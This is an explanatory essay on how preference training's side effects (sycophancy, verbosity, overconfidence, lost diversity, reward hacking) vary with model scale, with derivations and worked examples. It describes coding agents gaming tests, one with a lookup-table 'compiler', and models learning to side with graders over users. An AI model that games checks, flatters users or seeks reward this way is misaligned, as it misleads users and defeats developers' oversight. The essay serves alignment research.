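# Do the side effects of preference training shrink or grow with model scale?

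## Preference training, its side effects and the meanings of scale

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgments about which of two answers is better. It helped turn systems that could only continue a text into assistants such as ChatGPT, and most developers of chat models now use some form of it. The judgments come from people or from models that imitate people's judgments, and both make mistakes. A model can therefore pick up habits that earn good ratings without improving its answers. It may agree with a user who is wrong, write at needless length, sound more confident than it should, give everyone the same answer, or exploit a loophole in the grading.

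If these habits fade as models grow, part of the problem will go away with the next generation, but if they worsen, developers will have to correct each generation more than the last. Studies are hard to compare, partly because they measure the habits differently and partly because "grow" can mean several things.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B, given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", names George W. Bush and then runs on through the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B,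 which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama base model further, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Post-training is everything done to turn a base model into a model like Tülu 3.

Preference training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers that people have written. Later developers copied the recipe for InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes that recipe. The team hired about 40 contractors, and its fine-tuning data covered about 13,000 prompts.

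Writing good answers is slow, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two, so the next step is to collect preferences. Ouyang and colleagues asked each labeler to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data contained a fair amount of disagreement before training began.

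These pairs train a reward model, a second language model whose last layer puts out a single number instead of a next token. The usual assumption about how the numbers relate to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(A) − r(B)) over all pairs, where A is the answer the labeler chose. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change nothing.

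The last step is reinforcement learning. The model in training, which the field calls the policy, writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward answers that score well. The policy π tries to maximize

average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the policy as it stood before this step. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. One takes answers that the trained policy writes, asks how much likelier each has become than it was at the start, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. An answer that has become twice as likely contributes about 0.69 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The weight λ, which many papers write as β, sets the price of moving. A small λ allows strong optimization, and a large one keeps the policy close to home.

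Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimization, in which the measured reward keeps rising past some point while true quality stalls or falls. This happens because the reward model only approximates human judgment. It learned from answers resembling those of the starting policy, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's answers grow less like them.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shorter route, known as DPO. The objective above has an exact solution, and from that solution one can write the reward of any answer in terms of the policy itself: λ times the logarithm of the answer's new probability over its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry compares two answers to the same prompt, so the prompt's term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only the preference pairs and the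 policy:

loss = −log σ( λ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − λ log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ), where A is the preferred answer.

Each training step makes A more likely relative to B, and the update is largest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling of answers during training, but it still depends on an imperfect judge, because the policy learns directly from flawed preference data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) observed over-optimization with DPO too, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

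### When a program does the judging

Current models usually also go through another kind of reinforcement learning, which *Tulu 3* (2024) named "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". A plainer name is "RL on checkable tasks". It keeps the objective of preference training but replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. The policy receives a fixed reward if the program confirms the answer, and nothing otherwise. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes preference training as teaching taste against a learned judge, and contrasts it with training against a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check.

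A reward model can give high scores for the wrong qualities in an answer. A checking program is normally accurate on what it checks, but it may check only part of what the user wanted, so software that passes its tests can still be broken.

Most finished models have been through both preference training and RL on checkable tasks. Lambert reports that the Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, then about a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 prompts for RL on checkable tasks. The Chinese company DeepSeek ended the training of its reasoning model R1 with a single stage that combined automatic checks with preference-based reward models. A fault in such a model may come from either source, and nobody can tell which from the finished model alone. This matters most for reward hacking, since many of the recent results concern coding agents, whose success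 depends on passing tests. Those results show what happens when a capable model optimizes an imperfect measure, but they are not direct evidence about preference training.

### Five side effects and how researchers measure them

Sycophancy is sacrificing accuracy or sound judgment to agree with or flatter the user. For example, a model might solve a math problem correctly, then apologize and adopt the user's mistake when told the answer looks wrong. Researchers commonly measure sycophancy by the flip rate, which is how often a model changes its answer when asked again after pushback. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using math and medical questions and four escalating forms of rebuttal, the last of which cites a source. They focused on cases where the model abandoned a correct answer, which they call regressive sycophancy.

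That restriction is important because a change of answer can also be an improvement. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user offers no new information from how often it corrects a wrong answer when the user supplies evidence. A good model should score low on the first and high on the second. Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that a single flip rate adds corrections and capitulations together. They also rerun every conversation with the user's objection deleted, because models sometimes change their answers even without one, and count only the difference between the two runs as an effect of the pushback.

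Flip rates can also be misleading when comparing models of different sizes. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), whether a model flips depends on both how strongly the user's suggestion shifts it and how far ahead its original answer was. If the same remark shifts two models by two units, a model whose answer led by one unit flips, while a model whose answer led by three does not, although the remark swayed both equally. If larger models start with bigger leads, their flip rates will fall even when they give as much weight to the user's opinion as small models do. The paper addresses this by sorting questions by the size of the initial lead and comparing results only where the leads are similar.

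Flip rates also don't measure sycophancy that involves no change of answer. Yang and colleagues therefore count how often a model agrees with political or philosophical views the user has just stated, and how often it validates people who describe a personal conflict and ask for advice.

Verbosity is length that adds nothing. An early language model asked how to sleep better might give one sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. In Lambert's example, a modern assistant answers the same question with headings, a list for tonight, a list for every day and a closing rule of thumb. The second answer may well be more useful, so measuring verbosity requires comparing length at equal quality, or quality at equal length, rather than just counting words.

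Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how badly answer length can distort an uncorrected comparison. AlpacaEval is a test in which a GPT-4 model reads two answers to each of 805 instructions and picks the better one. They set a version of GPT-4 against its own ordinary answers, and it won 22.9% of the comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they fitted a statistical model that predicts the winner from which systems are competing, how much their answers differ in length, and how hard the instruction is. They then set the difference in length to zero, which narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction may also remove some of the credit that long answers earn by containing more. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses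 a simpler method, comparing the win rates of training runs whose answers have the same average length.

Calibration is the match between confidence and correctness. Of all the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, mention language models that invent court decisions and cite them with complete assurance, so that a reader gets no warning. The usual measure is expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

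ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − confidence|.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It gives 60 of them with 90% confidence and gets 70% of those right, a gap of 20 percentage points. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 60% of those right, so there is no gap. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the share of answers in each group, which is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

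The figure depends on how the researcher draws the bins and measures the model's confidence. Researchers can use the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens, which users mostly don't see, or ask the model to state a percentage, and the same model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model could also score a perfect zero without indicating which answers to trust, by always reporting its own average accuracy.

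Loss of diversity shows up when a model is asked the same open question many times. Ten people asked for a riddle would probably give ten different riddles, while a chat model asked ten times may give two or three. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures this by drawing ten answers to a prompt, grouping those that don't differ in a way that matters to a reader, and counting the groups. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. A small classifier does the grouping, and it agreed with human judgments on 79% of test pairs, which is good enough for averages over many prompts but not for judging a single prompt. Ten different pieces of nonsense would get the top diversity score, so the benchmark has a second score that gives credit only to new answers, in proportion to their quality.

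Reward hacking is scoring well by a route the designers did not intend. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build large programs from a written specification and a set of visible tests. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of the test inputs. They measure reward hacking by the gap between the share of visible tests passed and the share of hidden tests passed. For a database, the visible tests try each command separately, and the hidden tests combine the same commands in one query, as a user would. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden tests has a gap of 35 points.

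An agent can honestly try to make the commands work together and fail, so Zhao and colleagues are too quick to treat any positive gap as a sign of gaming. *Countdown-Code* (2026) says that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones does not by itself prove reward hacking, and it relies instead on a monitor that inspects the code for copied test values and hard-coded answers. A test gap can also miss gaming. *EvilGenie* (2025) describes three cases in which the coding agent Claude Code used a shortcut that passed both visible and hidden tests without solving the general problem. Honest failures are the greater worry when comparing model sizes, because weaker models make more of them and a test gap can therefore make small models look more dishonest than they are.

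These five categories overlap. In preference training, the policy can exploit the reward model, and the corresponding gap is between the reward model's score and a better judge's rating. If a reward model gives higher scores to long or flattering answers, a policy that learns to write them is hacking its reward, and researchers may classify the result as verbosity, sycophancy or over-optimization.

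### What can grow

A claim that a side effect "gets worse with scale" may refer to any of the following.

- Policy parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model in training. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.
- Reward-model parameters. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters for all three policies, because this saved computing power and because training at 175 billion could be unstable. Their smallest policy thus had a judge more than four times its own size, and their largest had a judge about one-thirtieth of its size.
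- The number of preference comparisons. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts; Tülu 3 used about a million pairs. More comparisons can average out careless labeling, but they cannot remove a bias that most labelers share.
- The amount of optimization. Longer training and a smaller λ both increase it, and KL divergence is the usual gauge. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues varied it separately from model size, with seven values of λ at each of three sizes. The same λ led to different KL divergences at different sizes, so holding λ fixed does not hold the optimization fixed.
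- General capability, usually a score on some broad test. Zhao and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Researchers often fall back on such scores because the makers of closed models seldom publish parameter counts.

In commercial development, these quantities tend to rise together. A company's newer model may be larger, have a better reward model and more preference data, and spend longer in reinforcement learning. A survey of released models can show that a fault became rarer from one generation to the next, but not which change was responsible. An experiment that varies one quantity and holds the others fixed can identify the cause, but usually in models far smaller than those people use. It matters which change was responsible because the effects could run in opposite directions. A larger reward model might be harder to exploit, while a more capable policy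 might get better at finding its errors.

### Level and added effect

Two studies can also disagree because one reports how often the finished model shows a fault (the level) and the other reports how much of that fault a stage of training caused (the added effect).

| | Error before training | Error after training | Added effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Large model | 10% | 35% | 25 points |

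After preference training, the large model errs on 35% of questions and the small one on 50%, so the large model is the better one to use. But training raised the large model's error rate more, so "the problem shrinks with scale" is true only if "the problem" means the final error rate rather than the increase caused by training.

Even the size of the added effect depends on how it is measured. Training multiplied the large model's errors by 3.5 and the small model's by less than 1.7. But the large model also had more correct answers to lose. If training spoiled correct answers and repaired no wrong ones, it spoiled 25 of every 90 correct answers in the large model (about 28%) and 20 of every 70 in the small one (about 29%). By that measure, the effect was almost the same in both models and slightly larger in the small one. None of these measures is the single right one, so anyone claiming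 a trend with size should state which they used.

Real models show the same separation. Yang and colleagues measured how often Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, two open models with published copies from each stage of training, agreed with users' stated opinions. Both finished models sided with the user 93.5% of the time, so testing only those versions would not have shown that the training stages contributed differently. Preference training had added 7.2 percentage points in Tülu 3 and only 2.2 in OLMo 3, where the later stage of RL on checkable tasks added 11.7.

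Measuring an added effect therefore requires a copy of the model from before that stage of training, and companies rarely release one for their leading systems. If the earlier copy is a base model, the comparison is harder still, because base models do not hold conversations. Yang and colleagues gave base models a plain question-and-answer format instead of the chat format and discarded incoherent replies, such as those in which the model went on to invent its own questions. Their base-model figures therefore come from a different kind of prompt and a filtered set of answers, whereas the step from supervised fine-tuning to preference training compares two models that can both hold a conversation.

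## What theory predicts about size

The preference training objective has an exact solution, the same one that underlies DPO. We can use this solution to predict the added effect of preference training without an earlier copy of the model, and to identify where model size can and can't matter.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt, and let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy gives answer y. The policy that maximizes average reward minus λ times the KL divergence is

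π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve the equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = λ log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z, and put that back into the objective. For any policy π, the objective becomes

λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best choice is π = π*.

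Training toward this optimum reweights answers that the model could already give. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* likens the process to revising a belief, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. For any two answers Z cancels, which leaves a formula for their odds:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/λ).

The optimum does not depend directly on parameter count. Two models that start with the same probabilities and train on the same rewards with the same λ have the same optimum, even if one has a thousand times as many parameters. Size can affect the result only by changing the starting policy, the reward model's errors, or how much optimization the training run achieves.

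That last route exists because real training runs stop short of the optimum. Some runs have no penalty. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set λ to zero in most of the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. At λ = 0 the optimum would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. In practice training ends long before that, so the stopping point, rather than the penalty, limits how far the model moves from where it started.

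### A worked example

Suppose every answer to some prompt is either flattering or candid. Before preference training, a small model flatters with probability 0.30 and a large one with probability 0.10. The two kinds of answer deserve the same score, but the reward model overrates flattery by one point. With λ at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. Each of the last two rows of the table changes one setting for the large model.

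| | Flattery before | Reward error | λ | Flattery after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.30 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Large model | 0.10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Large model, better reward model | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Large model, stronger optimization | 0.10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

With the same reward model and the same λ, the large model flatters less than the small one after training. Whether the effect added by training shrinks or grows with size again depends on the measure. Training raises the rate of flattery by 35 percentage points in the large model and 46 in the small one, but it multiplies the rate by 4.5 in the large model and only 2.5 in the small one. The odds of flattery grow by the same factor in both.

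The large model's results alone range from 0.23 to 0.86. This range is wider than the gap between the two models in the first two rows, so a difference in λ or in reward models can easily outweigh a difference in size.

### How preference training amplifies sycophancy

The example assumed an error in the reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out which errors matter and where they come from. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common name for preference training with a reward model.) They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and they sort the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Their first theorem gives the change in the rate of agreement at the optimum:

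change = Cov(agreement, exp(r/λ)) / Z,

where the covariance runs over answers that the starting policy would write. Sycophancy rises exactly when agreeing answers tend to carry the larger exponential weights. Since each answer either agrees or corrects, the formula can also take the form

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the starting rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/λ) among agreeing and correcting answers. For the large model in the example, p(1 − p) is 0.09, m₁ is 7.39, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.64, which gives the increase of 0.35 in the table.

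A policy's size affects the prediction mainly through the factor p(1 − p). This factor is close to zero when the starting policy almost always corrects the user, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge largely avoids the amplification. Their conclusion holds only for moderate optimization. If a model agrees with a false belief once in a thousand answers, training with a one-point error and λ at 0.5 would keep that rate below 1%. Under stronger optimization, with λ at 0.1, the same error would multiply the odds by about 22,000 and raise the rate to 96%.

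When optimization is weak, the covariance condition reduces to a comparison of averages. Sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. Under strong optimization, sycophancy can rise even when agreeing answers have the lower mean, because the exponential gives great weight to a few very high scores. Suppose that correcting answers all score 0.5, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 3, for a mean of 0.15. If a model starts by agreeing 10% of the time, training against this reward lowers that rate to about 9% under weaker optimization (λ = 2) but raises it to 46% under stronger optimization (λ = 0.5).

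Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers to the labelers. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create this gap. If human choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, agreeing answers get a higher mean reward if and only if the log-odds that labelers choose the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs, is positive. A majority for agreement isn't enough. If labelers prefer agreement by 60 to 40 on nine pairs but reject it by 99 to 1 on a tenth, the average log-odds is slightly negative, and the reward model will on average score correction higher.

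Labelers might favor agreement because a supportive answer feels kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the second cause is stronger when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, and that using separate labelers would therefore make models less sycophantic.

The derivation assumes unlimited preference data, a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern in it, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. A larger reward model and a larger dataset bring training roughly closer to these conditions, so they remove random error but reproduce the labelers' average bias more faithfully. The third row of the table, where a better reward model halves the error, applies only to the part of the error that did not come from this bias.

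Shapira and colleagues tested how often the condition holds, using factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong belief or an objection to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled N answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score, which is another way of optimizing against a reward model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher mean score and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. But the 30 to 40% figure may not carry over to ordinary training, because the scored answers came from a model instructed to agree or to correct, while the theorem concerns answers that the starting policy would write without such instructions.

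Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is λ log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the example it is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the reward model's error. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting one, the policy trained with this penalty stays closest to the ordinary result of preference training, so it should lose the least of what training was meant to teach. The developer needs a program that detects agreement, which is often implicit, as in which facts an answer includes. A policy trained against that program can learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues proved that their penalty is the smallest sufficient one but did not train a model with it.

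### Lost diversity and overconfidence

Preference training can narrow a model's answers even when the reward model makes no mistakes. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) derives this from the odds formula. A "mode" is a cluster of probable answers, such as stories that share one plot. If two stories are equally likely at first and their rewards differ by only 0.1, then with λ at 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, the optimal policy favors the better story by a factor of exp(100), more than 10^43. It would almost never produce the worse story, even though a reader might hardly notice the difference in quality.

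When two answers have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps their starting odds, whatever the value of λ. If a math problem has two correct solutions and the starting policy gives one 15 times as often as the other, RL on checkable tasks preserves that ratio at the optimum. When the rarer answer has the higher reward, λ determines which one the policy favors. In one of the paper's simulations, the common mode had a reward of 0.75 and the rare one 1.0, and the policy switched to favoring the rare one once λ fell below about 0.13. The policy would give both with similar frequency only near that value.

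*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that any answer the starting policy could give keeps a nonzero probability, and infers that the KL penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but an answer with a probability of 10^-43 will never appear in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to maximizing average reward, which the penalty counteracts. This fits the formula better, because as λ shrinks, the penalty does less to keep the policy from concentrating on its top-scoring answer.

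GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward. They choose an answer z above a quality threshold as an anchor, and replace the reward of every other answer y above the threshold with r(z) + λ log(π₀(z)/π₀(y)). Rare good answers get a bonus that exactly offsets their rarity, so the formula gives all good answers the same probability. In tests on language models and on models that design molecules, this improved diversity without reducing quality.

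A better reward model may make the loss of diversity worse. If a reward model cannot distinguish between two stories, it scores them equally, and training does not change their relative odds. A better model that detects labelers' slight preference for one story scores that story higher, and a small λ magnifies the difference.

The same reweighting produces overconfidence. Suppose a well-calibrated model answers questions with two options, gives its favored option a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time. Suppose the reward model scores each option by its real chance of being correct, 0.7 or 0.3. Training raises the probability of the favored option to 84% with λ at 0.5, and to 99% with λ at 0.1, but that option is still right only 70% of the time. Average reward is highest when the model always picks the likelier option, so training shifts probability toward that option until the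 probabilities no longer reflect the model's uncertainty.

A more accurate model has less room for this error. If it assigns 95% probability to its answers and is right 95% of the time, training with λ at 0.5 raises that probability to 99%, which is 4 percentage points above its accuracy, compared with 14 for the weaker model. Confidence that a model states in words follows the flattery example instead. If labelers prefer answers that sound sure, training makes confident wording more likely.

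### Four ways for a score to fail

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart's law, summarized in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), respond differently to scale.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone: tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is usually not the best one. For reward models, let the score be the true quality X plus independent noise Z. If both are normally distributed with an average of zero, Gao and colleagues show that

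expected quality, given a score of s = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When noise and quality have equal variance, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. If more preference data cuts the noise variance to a quarter, the expected quality rises to 3.2. This kind of noise makes a score overstate quality, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

That cannot explain over-optimization, in which quality falls while the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues observed such a fall and fitted a law to it, so either the noise in their reward models violated the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect caused it. Heavy-tailed noise, in which enormous errors are rare but not negligible, could produce such a fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than true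 quality has, quality falls as the score rises among the very highest scores.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes answers out of the range where score and quality were correlated. Expanding a one-sentence answer to a paragraph may improve it, and expanding it to ten pages will usually spoil it, but a reward model trained only on short answers may keep rewarding length. *Embedded Agency* notes that behavior changes sharply when this happens, which makes the change harder to anticipate than the effect of noise. Tests at small scale could miss it entirely.

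Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Careful writers tend to cite sources, so labelers may come to prefer answers with citations. A policy that adds unchecked citations then raises its score without becoming more accurate. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the correlation in the data is real. Experiments that change one feature and keep the rest of the answer the same would reveal the problem.

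Adversarial Goodhart occurs when an agent games the measure, as the coding agent did when it passed its tests with a lookup table instead of a working compiler. Finding and using a loophole takes some ability, so this kind is the most likely to grow with the policy's capability. But a reward model that improves at the same time may close loopholes as fast as the policy finds them, and theory alone does not predict which will be ahead.

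### Why varied training may favor general strategies

The optimum shows where training would end if it ran long enough, but not how fast a behavior grows on the way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rule for this speed under GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. With each batch, the log-weight of a behavior grows in proportion to the share of answers that show it, multiplied by their average advantage in reward. The log-weight of a behavior found in 10% of answers therefore grows a third as fast as it would at 30% with the same advantage. Rare behaviors start slowly and speed up as they spread. In the report's check on 318 training runs, combining a behavior's frequency after supervised fine-tuning with its advantage in reward predicted its growth better than frequency alone.

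This rule treats one habit at a time, but a model trained on many kinds of task can also learn strategies that work on all of them. One is reward-seeking, in which the model reasons about what the grader wants and acts on that. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make such traits more or less common, and tests it in experiments across different training pipelines. *Physics of RL*, a post that works through a toy model of such pressures, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

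Suppose a developer can run 10,000 updates. Spreading them evenly over 10 kinds of task gives each task's own skills 1,000 updates, while spreading them over 1,000 kinds gives each only 10. In both cases, all 10,000 updates can strengthen a habit of working out what the grader wants, provided that the habit carries over between tasks. With 1,000 kinds of task, the model has had little chance to learn each one properly, and the general habit may be the quicker way to a high reward.

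In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, the outcome also depends on how common reward-seeking was at the start. The rarer it is, the more varied training must be before it dominates, and this threshold is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. The result requires reward-seeking to earn more reward on average and to transfer at least as well as ordinary skills do. Larger models may be better at guessing what a grader will reward, which would help meet the first condition, but neither condition follows from size alone.

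Evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In a July 2026 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught copies of a model from different points in its training that the grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as the users, wanted something else. Copies from later in training sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 before and after RL on checkable tasks and found no such effect. This failed replication counts against the idea that this kind of training always produces reward-seekers, but it does not refute a theory that predicts growth only under certain conditions. Both tests concern RL on checkable tasks, so they apply to preference training only by analogy.

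### What grows, what shrinks and what developers control

Theory most clearly predicts improvement with scale on questions of fact. Larger models know more, so they start with fewer sycophantic answers and have less room for overconfidence. Larger reward models trained on more data also make fewer random errors. These reasons may not apply to opinions or personal advice, where knowing more facts does not settle what to say. For example, if larger models start out more inclined to echo a user's politics, the formula predicts that they will end up more sycophantic than smaller models at the same λ.

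Theory predicts that exploitation of the reward will grow with scale. A more capable policy can find more loopholes, stronger optimization moves the policy further toward answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and more varied training may favor reward-seeking. Answers may also become less diverse as reward models learn to make finer distinctions. For biases that labelers share, theory predicts neither growth nor shrinkage, because a larger reward model learns them along with everything else.

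Much of the rest depends on the developer, who chooses the labelers, the corrections to the reward and the strength of optimization. In the odds formula, the reward difference and λ matter only through their ratio, so a developer can cancel an improvement without noticing. In the example, a better reward model reduced the large model's flattery from 0.45 to 0.23. If the developer trusts the new reward model enough to also halve λ, flattery returns to 0.45.

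## Experiments where the true reward is known, and audits of reward models

Measuring over-optimization requires knowing an answer's true quality, not just its reward model score. People could rate the answers, but plotting one curve requires ratings at many stages of optimization, and comparing model sizes requires many curves. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human raters. They treated its preferences as correct by definition, so they could compute the "true" quality of any answer. They could then test whether reward models improve fast enough to keep up with the policies that train against them, which could not be determined from theory.

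### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which the paper calls the "gold" reward model. A policy wrote pairs of answers to prompts, and the researchers always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They used 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the other 10,000 for testing. They then optimized policies against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

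They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, the method that Shapira and colleagues also used, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. This leaves the policy itself unchanged, but the selected answers differ from its ordinary ones, and a formula gives the KL divergence between the two:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Choosing from 1,000 answers amounts to a move of 5.9 nats, and choosing from 60,000 to a move of 10.

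One of the prompts was a riddle about something that is full of holes but still holds water. With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of debris. Its proxy score was 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34, below the starting policy's average of zero. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts. For this riddle, the best of 30,000 answers had a higher gold score than "A sponge".

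### The over-optimization law

On average, the gold score rises at first and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in gold score over the starting policy. Then

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, α sets how much optimization raises true quality, and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. The values of α and β depend on the optimization method and the reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

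For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.15, which are illustrative round numbers, not fitted values. The table compares this reward model with one whose β is half as large.

| d | KL (nats) | Answers to choose from | Gain, β = 0.15 | Gain, β = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.45 | 1.13 |
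| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.20 |

True quality peaks at d = 2 with the original reward model and at d = 4 with the better one, and the gain at the peak is twice as large with the better one. At d = 4, true quality with the original reward model is back to where it started. With only six answers to choose from, the two reward models are hard to tell apart, so an experiment with light optimization could easily miss the difference.

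Under reinforcement learning, true reward peaks at a distance of d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. Because of the exponential, a small reduction in β has a disproportionately large effect. With α at 0.6, lowering β from 0.30 to 0.24 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the gain from 0.82 to 1.08.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt. They then extended the experiment to 60,000 answers. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data they had used to choose it.

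Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to different kinds of Goodhart's law. Noise, the regressional kind, lowers α, and they attribute β mainly to the extremal kind. Collecting fresh comparisons during training should therefore help, because the proxy is then trained on answers like the policy's current ones. If a developer covers the same distance in k rounds and trains a new reward model before each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of β·d·log k. In the example with β at 0.30, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 2.7 from 0.82 to 1.95. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction from the formula but did not test it, and the formula must break down when the rounds become very short.

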